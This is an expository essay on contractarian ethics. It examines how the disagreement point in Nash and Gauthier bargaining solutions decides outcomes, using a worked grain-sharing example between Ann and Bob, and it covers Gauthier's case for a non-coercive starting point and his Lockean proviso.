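# Non-coercive starting points for bargaining in contractarian ethics

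## The starting point of a bargain and why it decides the outcome

Contractarian theories in moral and political philosophy trace the authority of rules to agreement. On this view, a rule against theft binds people because rational, self-interested people would accept it in return for others accepting it too. Its modern form comes from Thomas Hobbes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* counts David Gauthier, Jan Narveson and the economist James Buchanan among the present-day thinkers who follow Hobbes. It distinguishes them from contractualists such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who assume that the parties to the agreement already want to justify their conduct to one another. In contractarian theories, the parties need not care about each other at all. If even such people would find moral rules worth adopting, a sceptic about morality has a reason to adopt them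 in terms that he accepts.

Every contractarian bargaining theory needs a description of how the parties would fare without an agreement, since each party compares a proposal with that outcome. Theorists' descriptions differ widely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* lists a condition of general egoism, a state of nature, and the rules that people already live under. The choice has moral consequences. If one party does well without an agreement only because he can rob the other, he will want payment for stopping, and a rational victim will pay it. Rawls described the resulting principle as "to each according to his threat advantage". The obvious remedy is to rule out such advantages before the bargaining begins, but a contractarian who does so on moral grounds has used morality to set up the agreement that was supposed to produce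 it.

### The bargaining problem

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to describe a negotiation in numbers, which makes it possible to state this precisely. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the procedure. The analyst lists the possible agreements, works out what happens if the parties fail to agree, and gives every outcome a utility for each party. Utilities are numbers that represent a party's preferences, including those among gambles, so a rational party picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

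This reduction leaves two things, the feasible set and the disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that the parties could reach by agreement. The disagreement point is the payoff each party gets if they make no agreement, and it is the baseline from which the bargain is measured. Gauthier's term "initial bargaining position" covers the disagreement point together with the holdings that parties may bring to the bargain. If the parties' payoffs share a common unit, so that adding them makes sense, the cooperative surplus is the amount that agreement adds to their total payoff at the disagreement point.

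Kıbrıs notes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, but any single party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. So no rational party accepts less than its disagreement payoff, and the parties bargain only over gains above those payoffs.

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for each such problem. Write *a* and *b* for the two parties' payoffs under an agreement, and *p* and *q* for their payoffs at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that makes this product as large as possible, with neither party below the disagreement point:

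(a − p) × (b − q)

Nash showed that only this rule meets all four of the following conditions. It never selects an agreement that could be improved for one party without hurting the other. It treats parties in symmetrical positions alike. Changing the units or zero point of a party's utility scale does not change the agreement. Nor does ruling out agreements that the parties would not have chosen.

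Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, thinks a second defence is the one that makes sense of the conditions. Imagine two people who take turns making offers and who both lose by delay. The economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that this game has a single credible outcome, which approaches a Nash solution, tilted towards the more patient player, as the pause between offers shrinks. Binmore reads the solution as a prediction of what self-interested people would settle on. He grants that it has no merit as an ethical idea, and compares it to a sum in arithmetic, where the only issue is accuracy. If he is right, a bargain isn't fair just because it satisfies Nash's formula.

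Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, uses a different rule, minimax relative concession. Each party begins with a claim: the most that he could get while the other still receives at least her payoff in the initial bargaining position. Each then gives something up. The size of a concession, as a share of what the party stood to gain, is

(claim − payoff) / (claim − initial payoff)

A party who gets his whole claim has a relative concession of 0, and one who gets nothing beyond his initial payoff has a relative concession of 1. The rule selects the outcome at which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. Binmore observes that, with two parties, the rule gives the same outcome as a solution that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975.

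Gauthier defends the rule by arguing that each person wants to concede as little as possible, so nobody can expect another rational person to make a concession that he would refuse to make himself. Binmore thinks this argument uses "concession" in two senses. At first the word means the fraction above, and anyone who wants a higher payoff trivially wants a smaller fraction. Later it means an act that two people in equivalent circumstances would both be willing to perform, and Gauthier gives no reason why equal fractions should make the circumstances equivalent. The objection weakens the derivation, though someone might still like the rule for other reasons.

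According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism, Gauthier gave up treating the foundation of morality as a bargaining problem in 2013 and proposed that rational cooperators maximize the smallest proportionate gain. A party's proportionate gain is its actual gain from cooperation divided by its greatest possible gain. If both gains are measured from the same minimum and the party's claim is the maximum, this fraction equals 1 minus the relative concession, so the arithmetic comes out the same. The revised rule still needs a minimum, a payoff that contains none of the benefits of cooperation, so it still requires a decision about where cooperation starts.

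### Ann and Bob

A small example shows how much depends on that decision. Ann has grown 3 bushels of grain and Bob has grown 6. If they cooperated, they would have 13 bushels in total, which they could divide however they like. Each bushel is worth one unit of utility to whoever gets it. A payoff can be negative, for example if one of them takes on a debt or does unpaid work for the other. The feasible set is then every pair of payoffs that adds up to 13 or less.

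In this setting both rules split the surplus equally, whatever the disagreement point. The surplus is s = 13 − p − q. If Ann's gain is g, Bob's gain is s − g, and the Nash product g(s − g) is largest when g is half of s. Under minimax relative concession, Ann can claim 13 − q and Bob can claim 13 − p. Each claim exceeds the claimant's initial payoff by s, so Ann's relative concession is (s − g)/s and Bob's is g/s. The larger of these fractions is smallest when they are equal, which again means g is half of s.

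The two rules agree when payoffs are freely transferable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* confirms for Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In other cases they can give different results. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff. The candidate wants it high, the Union wants it low, and only the candidate dislikes risk. Nash's solution sets the tariff at one third of the maximum, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets it at 0.38, which is better for the candidate. The two rules cannot differ in this way for Ann and Bob. If Ann and Bob end up with different amounts of grain, the starting point is responsible.

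In the first case, each keeps what he or she has grown and nobody interferes. The disagreement point is (3, 6), with Ann's payoff first, and neither party has gained by making the other worse off. These payoffs total 9 and the surplus is 4, so each gains 2, leaving Ann with 5 and Bob with 8. Gauthier's formula gives the same result, since Ann's claim is 7 and Bob's is 10, and each gives up 2 out of a possible 4.

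If Ann and Bob raid each other, then once each has settled on the effort worth spending on attack and defence, Ann has 4 and Bob has 1. Raiding cuts their total from 9 to 5, so the surplus from peace rises to 8. Each gains 4, so Ann gets 8 and Bob gets 5.

A third starting point assumes that Ann and Bob can bind themselves in advance to carry out threats if talks fail. A threat point is the disagreement point that results when each party commits itself to the threat that most improves its bargain. Textbooks use the term more loosely. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, for instance, uses it for any fallback position. Nothing in the story so far determines the threat point in the narrow sense, so assume it is (2, −3). The surplus is then 14 and each gains 7, so Ann gets 9 and Bob gets 4.

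| Starting point | Ann and Bob without agreement | Surplus | Ann and Bob with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed holdings | (3, 6) | 4 | (5, 8) |
| Mutual raiding | (4, 1) | 8 | (8, 5) |
| Threat point | (2, −3) | 14 | (9, 4) |

In every row they share the same 13 bushels and divide the surplus evenly, yet Bob's share falls by half from the top row to the bottom. In the last two rows he ends up with less than the 6 bushels he grew himself. He still gains from the agreement in both rows, and would be foolish to turn it down once the raiding or the threats are in place. In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) raised the problem of how to assess lopsided agreements that end a conflict, and wrote that "unhappily, I have no solution to it".

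The third row depends a little more on the assumptions than the others do. If no agreement could leave Bob with a payoff below zero, Ann could claim at most 13 bushels instead of 16, and minimax relative concession would give her 8.16. Nash's solution would still give her 9, because the parties would not have chosen any of the agreements this restriction rules out.

### Why an unused threat still counts

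In the example, Ann's final share is (13 + p − q)/2, where p is her disagreement payoff and q is Bob's. Her share therefore rises when her disagreement payoff rises and falls when Bob's rises. A threat that lowers her disagreement payoff by 1 bushel and Bob's by 2 raises her share by half a bushel. Ann gets a larger share when bargaining starts from the threat point than when it starts from raiding because her disagreement payoff drops from 4 to 2, but Bob's drops by twice as much.

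Gauthier dismissed threats of this sort because rational bargainers reach agreement and so never carry them out. He concluded that Ann cannot credibly make a threat she would not choose to carry out, and that the most effective threats "prove to be idle". Binmore replies that an event can shape behaviour without taking place. The agreement Ann and Bob reach depends on what would happen if they failed to agree, just as a chess player avoids a move because of the reply it would allow, even though that reply is never played.

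That answers half of Gauthier's point. Binmore largely agrees with the other half, which concerns credibility. Announcing a commitment doesn't make it binding. If burning Bob's barn would hurt Ann too, she has no reason to do it once talks have failed, and Bob, who can work this out, has no reason to give in. The threat is credible only if some mechanism would force Ann to carry it out, and a theorist who assumes such a mechanism must explain where it came from. Binmore declines to use Nash's threat game for a social contract for this reason, not because threats are wicked. His objection therefore doesn't rule out the bad bargain when Ann really can bind herself, or when she would burn the barn anyway.

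### Coercion and its baseline

Calling the two lower agreements in the table coerced and the top one free requires a separate baseline for coercion. A threat proposes to make someone worse off than some reference situation if he refuses, while an offer proposes to make him better off than that situation if he accepts. The same words can be either a threat or an offer depending on the reference situation, and theorists dispute which one to use.

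Suppose Ann tells Bob that she will leave his barn alone tonight if he gives her two bushels. If she has never raided him, he expects a quiet night, and she is threatening to make him worse off. If she has raided him every night for a year, he expects another raid. Compared with that expectation, refusing leaves him no worse off and accepting leaves him better off, so Ann seems to be offering him a benefit. Most people would still call it extortion, because they compare the outcome with what Bob has a right to, which includes not being robbed. But a contractarian who wants the agreement to explain why people have such rights cannot assume them when setting up the agreement.

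One could instead ask how Bob would fare if Ann were not there. This reference point uses no moral notions, and by it the nightly raid counts as coercion however regular it has become. But some harsh offers do not. Suppose Bob's crop fails and Ann, whose barn is full, agrees to feed him only if he works for her for a bare living. Her terms make him no worse off by this measure, since without her he would starve. The entry on contractarianism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "fine line" between coercion by the threat of violence and persuasion by the threat of penury. Where that line falls depends on the reference point, and a reader who finds Ann's terms coercive has probably gone back to thinking about what she owes Bob.

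The table contains the same ambiguity. The agreement at (8, 5) makes Bob four bushels better off than he is at (4, 1), but one bushel worse off than he is at (3, 6). Anyone who calls that agreement coerced has already taken the undisturbed holdings as the proper reference, so calling it coerced gives no independent reason to start from those holdings.

Forbidding violence during the bargaining doesn't help much either. Contractarians normally forbid it on prudential grounds, because if one party may use force to get a signature, the contract gives the other no more security than he had in the state of nature. But if Ann took grain in a raid last winter, it still counts as hers when the talks begin, even if she uses no force during them.

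### What payoffs leave out

A theorist who wants to keep force out of the starting point therefore has to know where the payoffs came from, but Nash's definition of the bargaining problem leaves that information out. In a second valley, where nobody has ever raided anyone, Ann has grown 4 bushels and hail has left Bob with 1. Cooperation would again yield 13. The feasible set and the disagreement point are the same as in the valley of raiders, so any rule that uses only these two things must give the same answer, (8, 5). Kıbrıs makes the general point that two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point count as one problem, however different they are physically.

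In *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986), the economist John Roemer argues against joining bargaining theory to justice, partly because the theory considers only the parties' utilities. His objection is not limited to coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normative economics illustrates it with an indivisible prize. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both recommend tossing a coin, whether the prize is one dollar for whichever party wins it or one dollar for one party and ten for the other. Utilities alone also cannot identify which division would result from trade among people who began with equal shares.

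In *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, a reply to Roemer, Scanlon (1986) agreed with him about bargaining theory but criticized him on other matters. He also accepted Roemer's conclusion that principles of justice must take account of which goods people are distributing as well as the satisfaction those goods produce. It seems that they must also take account of the goods' history. People arguing about justice cite facts such as Ann's having taken three bushels from Bob, but writing down only (4, 1) leaves that fact out.

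Binmore defends the sparse description because he wants to know what self-interested people would agree to. He argues that nothing beyond utilities will affect the result unless the theorist constrains the bargainers in ways he cannot explain. This is reasonable as a point about prediction, since Bob is in no stronger position if he lost his grain to hail than if he lost it to Ann. But it doesn't answer Roemer's complaint, which was about justice. Marco Mariotti has since tried to reconnect the two subjects. *Fair Bargains* derives the Nash solution from a weak and widely accepted criterion of distributive justice, which replaces the condition about impossible agreements. This gives the rule a better moral basis, but the disagreement point remains an input, so the outcome is still (8, 5) whether Bob lost his grain to hail or to Ann's raid.

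### Three ways to deal with force

Any decision about force must therefore be made when choosing the starting point, before the bargaining formula is applied. The three main proposals choose differently. Gauthier alone tries to remove coercion outright. He admits only holdings that a person has acquired without bettering himself at another's expense, which for Ann and Bob means (3, 6). Buchanan starts from the equilibrium of force, the position people have reached by raiding one another when they agree to stop, here (4, 1). Binmore starts from whatever arrangement exists now. Past violence may have shaped that arrangement heavily or hardly at all, so his principle does not correspond to any particular row in the table.

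Binmore understands why Gauthier wants these criteria, but finds the arguments for them ad hoc. He also doubts that a theorist can select a starting point, and thinks the circumstances of the bargain should make it "inevitable". Ann would object that she has 4 bushels under raiding and can expect 8 from a settlement, yet Gauthier asks her to bargain as though she had 3 and to accept 5. Gauthier cannot reply that the extra grain is stolen, since rules about theft are among the things the agreement is meant to establish, so he needs a reason that appeals to Ann's own interests.

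## Gauthier's argument that a coerced bargain will not be kept

Gauthier's reason is that Ann needs Bob to keep the bargain. Chapter VII of *Morals by agreement* illustrates this with a story about masters and slaves. The masters force the slaves to serve them, which takes effort and makes the slaves miserable. The masters offer to end the coercion if the slaves will go on serving voluntarily. Everyone would be better off, and the slaves agree. But once they are free, they see no reason to keep serving, because they agreed to serve in order to escape coercion that has now ended.

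The slaves served only because they were coerced, and they stopped when the coercion ended. The masters' mistake was to treat this service as something they already owned, so that the bargain only had to settle how to obtain it more easily. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* quotes Gauthier on this point. If you seize what I have produced and then propose a deal, he writes, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply".

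### The argument in four premises

Gauthier reasons backwards, from what it takes for people to keep an agreement to the position from which they must have bargained. The argument needs four premises:

1. Rational people will voluntarily keep an agreement that gives each of them a fair share of the benefits of cooperation, so nobody has to pay for enforcing it.
2. They will not voluntarily keep an agreement that gives them less than a fair share.
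3. If the starting point includes gains from coercion, the agreement gives someone less than a fair share, even if the bargaining itself is fair.
4. Each party gains more from fair, voluntary cooperation than from continued coercion.

If premises 2 and 3 are true, the victim of a coerced bargain will not keep it voluntarily. If premises 1 and 4 are also true, even a party that is good at coercion does better to give up what it gained by coercion before the bargaining begins, because the others will keep their side only if it does.

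Premise 1 needs a defence, since a self-interested person seems to have no reason to keep an agreement once she has benefited from it. Gauthier defends it with his theory of constrained maximization. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for him at the time, so he breaks an agreement whenever he gains by doing so. A constrained maximizer sticks to a joint plan with people she expects to do the same, even when she could gain by cheating them. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, explains how this disposition could benefit her. People can judge one another's dispositions fairly well, though not perfectly, and they refuse to deal with those they expect to cheat. A constrained maximizer therefore gets chances to cooperate that a straightforward maximizer does not.

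That is a reason to keep agreements, but not yet a reason to keep only fair ones. For premise 2, Gauthier distinguishes two kinds of constrained maximizer. A broadly compliant person keeps any agreement that leaves her better off than she would be if nobody cooperated. A narrowly compliant person keeps an agreement only if its outcome is nearly fair and nearly optimal, meaning that hardly any benefit is wasted. Gauthier needs people to be narrowly compliant, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, reconstructs the argument that they will be. If broad compliance were rational, other people would do well to demand most of the benefit, and broad compliers would end up with very little because they accept anything better than no cooperation. Nobody can exploit narrow compliers in this way, because a person who demands more than a fair share finds no partners where everyone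 is narrowly compliant.

Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes Gauthier's remark that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". A critic could say that the word "fair" in premise 3 already contains the conclusion. Ann and Bob split the surplus equally whether they start from undisturbed holdings or from raiding, and Ann could call either result fair relative to its starting point. Uzan-Milofsky complains more generally that Gauthier builds his moral standards into his theory instead of deriving them from it. To avoid the charge, Gauthier has to show that Bob has a reason of his own to reject terms based on raiding, whether or not anyone calls them fair.

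### The treaty between Ann and Bob

Suppose that Ann and Bob have been raiding each other and bargain from (4, 1) to a treaty that gives Ann 8 bushels and Bob 5. The treaty covers every later harvest, and the figures stay the same each year. Bob will soon notice that he would have 6 bushels if he stopped cooperating and Ann left him alone. Only the prospect of renewed raiding keeps him to the treaty, so he is in much the same position as the freed slaves. If they had bargained from (3, 6), Bob would have 8 bushels, 2 more than he can get on his own, and he would want to go on cooperating even if he were sure that Ann would never raid him again.

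This is why Gauthier rejects Buchanan's starting point, the balance that people reach by raiding and defending. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, reports two reasons. First, the threat behind the treaty is unreal, because a return to raiding would benefit nobody. Ann herself would drop from 8 bushels to 4. Second, if a raider gets better terms than a peaceful neighbour, anyone who expects to negotiate has a reason to raid first.

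The claim that the threat is unreal needs qualifying. If Bob withdraws from the treaty, Ann loses her 8 bushels and would have 3 without raiding or 4 with it, so she would probably raid. Bob can foresee this, and he is better off keeping the treaty. The threat becomes empty only when Bob offers Ann something she prefers to raiding. He could propose that they go on cooperating on the terms they would have reached from (3, 6), which give her 5. Carrying out the threat would then leave her one bushel worse off. So Gauthier's point holds against Ann if Bob refuses the unfair treaty and offers a fair one, but not if he only withdraws.

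The argument works better against the threat point. Gauthier associates this point with the economist John Harsanyi and, according to Torek, rejects it for essentially the same reason. At (2, −3), Ann gets less than she would by raiding Bob or even by leaving him alone, so her threat is not credible unless she has bound herself in advance. Binmore also requires threats to be credible.

### Whether people keep even fair agreements

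Voluntary compliance is more plausible between two farmers than across a whole nation. Buchanan raised this difficulty for premise 1 in "The Gauthier Enterprise", which appeared in the same issue of Social Philosophy & Policy (1988) as Gauthier's reply to his critics. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Buchanan argued that cooperation becomes less likely as the number of people grows. Gauthier's rule would tell someone to keep cooperating in a larger group only if each of the others were more likely to cooperate than in a smaller one, and common sense suggests the opposite.

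Gauthier answered that bonds of community develop naturally and that his theory requires only widespread, not universal, compliance. He gave the example of taxation. If a government spends the money wisely, each citizen can expect to do better in a society where he and most others pay voluntarily than in one where people pay only what the state extracts by force. Uzan-Milofsky objects that in a large country nobody notices one person's evasion, and it makes almost no difference to the total. It is also unclear how honest taxpayers could stop an evader from using a road or a lighthouse. If excluding him costs a lot, they have replaced one expensive system of enforcement with another.

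This objection weakens the case for a non-coercive start more than it first seems to. If a large society needs police and courts to enforce even a fair agreement, the same police and courts could enforce an unfair one. Bob's unwillingness to keep the treaty voluntarily would then give Ann much less reason to offer him better terms, since she would not be relying on his goodwill in either case. Gauthier could still argue that unfair terms cost more to enforce because more people resist them. That is plausible, but a ruling group might be willing to pay the extra cost, depending on how large it is.

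### Why Bob might keep an unfair treaty

Even without police, Bob has a reason to comply, because he gets 5 bushels under the treaty and 1 without it. A broadly compliant Bob would keep the treaty for that reason alone, so the argument works only if he is narrowly compliant.

According to *24. Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier concedes that people will acquiesce in an unfair deal if it is better than nothing. The post gives the example of South Africa, where ending apartheid did not require people to undo every act of colonialism first. But Gauthier claims that cooperation without his proviso, the rule against bettering oneself by making others worse off, "tends to be unstable". Where it lasts, it depends on ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology, all of which in his view undermine the equal rationality of the parties. Bob might pay Ann because he grew up believing that her family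 has a right to tribute, and he might well stop if he thought about it clearly. The point about technology is less convincing, because if Ann has a gun and Bob has a pitchfork, paying her may be his most rational choice.

The philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman attacked premise 2 in 1987. Uzan-Milofsky credits them with the claim that some unfair bargains are both stable and rational. Koons sets out a further objection of theirs, about whether a person gains by being narrowly compliant. Narrow compliers deter greed by refusing to deal with greedy people, but everyone benefits from the deterrence, including broad compliers, who also get to trade with the greedy. One person who switches from narrow to broad compliance gains partners and has almost no effect on how many greedy people there are. Broad compliers are therefore free riders. Koons illustrates the problem with these payoffs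 for two members of a larger society, with the first person's payoff listed first:

| | Second person narrow | Second person broad |
|---|---|---|
| First person narrow | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First person broad | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each does better by being broadly compliant, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that they both be narrowly compliant. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of problem constrained maximization was meant to solve, and it recurs in the choice of disposition.

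The free-rider objection doesn't apply if Ann and Bob are alone in their valley. Bob is then the only person Ann can exploit, so he gets the full benefit of being known as someone who won't pay. The objection does apply if Ann has a thousand neighbours, because one man's refusal hardly affects whether she takes up raiding, but he still loses the difference between 5 bushels and 1.

Koons proposes a repair in which narrow compliers cooperate only on fair terms, and only with people who share this disposition. Broad compliers then can no longer trade with narrow ones. In his revised figures, two narrow compliers get 3 each and two broad compliers get 2 each. If one is narrow and the other broad, the narrow one gets 0 and the broad one gets 1. When both are narrow, neither gains by becoming broad, and both do better than if both were broad. But if everyone is broadly compliant, nobody gains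 by being the first to change. Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form, that a person has reason to refuse unfair terms if enough others refuse them too.

Gauthier's claim about ideology and technology gives him a partial answer to Kraus and Coleman, since he could say that the stable unfair bargains they have in mind are not between equally rational people. Uzan-Milofsky thinks that objections to the unique rationality of narrow compliance need not trouble Gauthier, because he later gave up the assumption of equal rationality. But by her own account, that assumption was what made narrow compliance the only rational kind, so giving it up seems to weaken the support for premise 2.

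### Why Ann would accept 5

Gauthier has a harder time answering Ann's objection to settling for 5. His best reply begins by pointing out that raiding wins her only 4 of the 8, and that the other 4 come from Bob's cooperation. If Bob will not cooperate on those terms, she is choosing between 5 and 4 and should take the 5.

But Ann can say the same thing to Bob. If she will cooperate only on her terms, he has to choose between 5 and 1. Koons describes the choice of a standard of fairness as a coordination problem with conflicting preferences. Both parties would rather agree on either standard than on none, but each prefers a different one.

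Raiding also makes holding out less risky for Ann than for Bob. Suppose each can insist on their own terms or accept the other's, and they go back to raiding if both insist. Ann can get 5 for certain by accepting Bob's terms. If she insists, she gets 8 when he gives way and 4 when he doesn't, so insisting is worthwhile if she thinks he has a better than one in four chance of giving way. Bob can also get 5 for certain, but if he insists he gets either 8 or 1, so the chance of Ann giving way must be better than four in seven. Gauthier could answer that a rational Bob would never give way and that Ann should know it. But this answer repeats premise 2, which Kraus and Coleman have given reasons to doubt.

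Premise 4 fails altogether if Ann is strong enough. If raiding would bring her 6 bushels instead of 4, she would lose by accepting 5, and Gauthier does not ask her to. In a passage that Uzan-Milofsky quotes, he puts mutual benefit ahead of the proviso, so the terms must leave each party better off than without cooperation and need be only as fair as that allows. Ann must therefore get more than 6 of the 13 bushels, which leaves Bob less than 7. Gauthier set out to keep coercion from affecting the terms, but a sufficiently strong raider still gets better terms because of her strength.

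The same limit applies to the masters. If slavery brings them more than they could get by dealing with free people, they have no reason to free anyone, and the story shows only that they cannot have voluntary service on the terms they proposed. Buchanan thought that the weak might rationally agree to work for the strong. *24. Morals by Agreement* reports that Gauthier concludes the proviso holds only between equals, because people with a large technological advantage may do better by coercing others. The post then comments that this seems to make it rational for a government to coerce its citizens in ways that would not be rational for the citizens themselves.

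Buchanan's 1988 essay contains another objection that bears on premise 4. Cooperation among some people can harm others, as when two firms form a duopoly at their customers' expense. Gauthier replied that cooperation has value for those who take part, and that its disvalue for others "need not be worrying". This reply is consistent with his theory, which gives people a reason to avoid coercing others only if they hope to cooperate with them. It also means the masters could cooperate fairly with one another in holding down the slaves.

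Gauthier still has a second reason for rejecting Buchanan's starting point, which is that it encourages raiding. Koons gives a numerical version. If the terms of cooperation ignore raiding, two people who leave each other alone get 3 each. If the terms reflect raiding, each does better by raiding, whatever the other does, and they end up with 2 each. Both would therefore choose terms that ignore it. But these figures are for two people who are equally good at raiding, and Ann is better at it than Bob. She ends up with 8 when the terms reflect raiding and 5 when they don't, so the waste gives her no reason to change the rule.

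Koons rejects the argument on different grounds. People could base the terms on how each would fare in an imaginary conflict, given their natural abilities, and ignore any weapons or walls they had actually built. Nobody would then gain by raiding or arming, but Ann would still get more than her peaceful holdings justify, because she would win the imaginary conflict. So people can avoid rewarding raids without ignoring the ability to raid.

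Ann might also face several weaker people acting together. Koons imagines one strong but unproductive person living with two weaker, productive people who would be better off without her. They could combine to kill her or lock her up, so if they bargain as a bloc, they can insist on a non-coercive starting point and she has to accept it. This gives the strong person a selfish reason to accept Gauthier's terms, but the reason is that the others can now coerce her, and Koons doesn't think that justifies Gauthier's starting point.

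Even if Ann is persuaded to give up whatever she has gained by coercion, Torek points out that this does not establish what she and Bob should start with. In the simple world that Gauthier borrows from Buchanan, goods fall on people in fixed quantities, and Gauthier says that each person should keep what has fallen on him. Torek asks why it should matter whom a good happened to fall on. Ann and Bob have at least grown their grain, so the case for (3, 6) rests on more than luck. But Gauthier still needs a test of which gains count as coercive, and a reason why people should own what they grow.

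## Gauthier's proviso: no gain by making others worse off

Gauthier uses one rule, the proviso, to determine which gains Ann and Bob must give up before they bargain. He also tries to derive from it their rights to their bodies, their harvests and eventually their land.

### From Locke to Gauthier

The English philosopher John Locke used labour to explain how someone could come to own a thing that everyone had held in common. People own their bodies and therefore their work, so a person who mixes work with unowned land makes the land his own. Torek lists two conditions that Locke attached. The owner must use what he takes, or at least not waste it, and he must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Anyone who fences off a scarce kind of land leaves less of it for everyone else, and Gauthier remarks that the second condition, taken seriously, would stop people from acquiring anything scarce.

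The American philosopher Robert Nozick reworded this condition but kept its purpose. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) quotes his version from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which says that taking an unowned thing does not create a permanent property right if people who are no longer free to use it end up worse off as a result. A farmer could satisfy this rule even where land is scarce, for example by hiring the people who used to graze their animals on his field and paying them enough to live as well as before.

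Gauthier changed Nozick's rule in several ways. Torek explains that Gauthier found a flat ban on worsening other people's situation too strict, because sometimes a person can obey it only by worsening his own, so he added an exception for those cases. He also extended the rule from acquiring property to every kind of interaction, to rule out freeloading and parasitism in general. He gave it a more basic role by trying to derive from it even people's ownership of their bodies, which Locke defended with a theological argument, as Hubin and Lambeth note. But the rule binds fewer people than Locke's did, because Gauthier claims only that it is rational to accept it when dealing with people one expects to cooperate with.

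### The rule and the absence test

Torek's account of the rule breaks down into four clauses:

1. Do not worsen another person's situation, unless you would otherwise worsen your own.
2. If you have to worsen someone's situation to protect your own, keep that person's loss as small as you can.
3. If you cannot avoid a loss of your own, you may keep it as small as you can.
4. Apart from this, pursue your interests in any way you like.

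To decide whether Ann has worsened Bob's situation, Gauthier uses the absence test, which compares Bob's situation with what he could expect in her absence. To decide whether Ann has bettered her own situation through dealing with Bob, Gauthier asks whether she prefers the result to what she would have had without him. Hubin and Lambeth point out that the two comparisons have to differ, because it makes no sense to ask how well Ann would be doing in her own absence.

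Suppose Ann pushes Bob into the river to take his boat. Without her he would be dry and would still have the boat, so she has gained by worsening his situation. If Bob falls in by himself and Ann walks past, he drowns, but he would have drowned without her too. She has failed to better his situation, which the proviso does not forbid. Lehning describes this distinction between worsening and failing to better as essential to Gauthier's rule. Any duty to rescue Bob would have to come from the agreement that people later make.

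Gauthier gives the example of two people who fish along the same river. The one upstream dumps his waste in the water, which kills many of the fish downstream. The downstream fisher is clearly worse off than if he had the river to himself. But the upstream fisher catches no more than he would if nobody lived below him, so he has not taken advantage of anyone, and Gauthier concludes that he does not violate the proviso.

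The same reasoning allows some large harms for the sake of small gains. Suppose a flood is about to wash away Ann's basket of apples, and the only way to save it is to divert the water onto Bob's house. If Bob did not live there, she would divert the water and keep the apples. Sparing his house would therefore leave her worse off than in his absence, so the proviso permits her to flood it. The second clause doesn't help Bob, because there is no less harmful way to save the apples. Hubin and Lambeth think an adequate rule would need some requirement of proportion, though they do not work one out.

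### Why Ann and Bob start at (3, 6)

Assume that Ann would still have grown 3 bushels and Bob 6 if each had been alone. At (3, 6), each has what they would have had in the other's absence. If either takes grain from the other, the taker rises above that level and the other falls below it, which violates the proviso. Ann does this at the raiding position, (4, 1), where she has 1 bushel more than she would have had without Bob, and he has 5 fewer than he would have had without her.

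The threat point, (2, −3), is harder to exclude, because Gauthier states his rule in two ways that he treats as equivalent. The longer version is the first clause above. The shorter one, which Hubin and Lambeth consider his clearest, "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction which worsens the situation of another". At the threat point Ann has ruined Bob but has only 2 bushels, fewer than she would have without him. Since she has not bettered her situation, she satisfies the shorter version, but she violates the longer one because she could have left Bob alone and kept her 3 bushels. Torek follows the shorter version and concludes that the proviso permits great harm as long as the person who inflicts it does not benefit. Gauthier needs the longer version to make (3, 6) the only possible starting point, though he also argues separately that Ann would never carry out such a threat.

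### From the proviso to rights

Gauthier derives a set of rights from the proviso, which is a rule about actions, by asking who can use a thing without violating it. In Hubin and Lambeth's summary, a person is at liberty to use something if using it does not violate the proviso. She has an exclusive right to it if, in addition, anyone else who used it would violate the proviso. Gauthier applies this method in four steps.

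Gauthier begins with people's bodies and abilities. If Ann were absent, Bob could still use his own arms but not hers. So he gains nothing from her presence when he uses his own arms. If he forces her to work for him, he gains something he could not have had without her, and she loses the use of her strength for her own purposes. Each therefore has an exclusive right to their own powers.

The proviso also applies to what people produce. Bob grows grain that he intends to eat. If Ann seizes it, he loses his labour and she gains, because the grain would not exist without him. But the proviso gives Bob less than ownership as people usually understand it. Ann may take a bushel without his consent if she leaves him something that makes up for his whole loss, such as cloth worth as much to him as the grain. If she had needed his consent, perhaps he could have demanded twice as much cloth. Gauthier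 calls what she owes him full compensation and contrasts it with market compensation, the price at which Bob would sell voluntarily.

The third step changes the verdict in the river case. Once the two fishers intend to trade, the one upstream can profit from his pollution because, as Torek explains, it reduces his neighbour's catch and makes the neighbour want to buy more of his fish. The polluter now gains by making his neighbour worse off, so he must compensate him for the damage. Gauthier extends this requirement to everyone who intends to enter a market, so each must pay for the costs his activities impose on others.

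The last step introduces exclusive ownership of land. Several families share an island, and Eve, the head of one family, wants part of it for her family alone. In return she gives up her right to use the rest. If she can count on keeping her plot, she has good reason to farm it intensively, so her family can live well on a fairly small area. The others then have more land per head than before, and they can trade for her surplus. Gauthier concludes that Eve's claim makes nobody worse off. Anyone who tried to restore common use would destroy these benefits and so gain at most people's expense, which violates the proviso. Eve therefore has an exclusive right to her plot.

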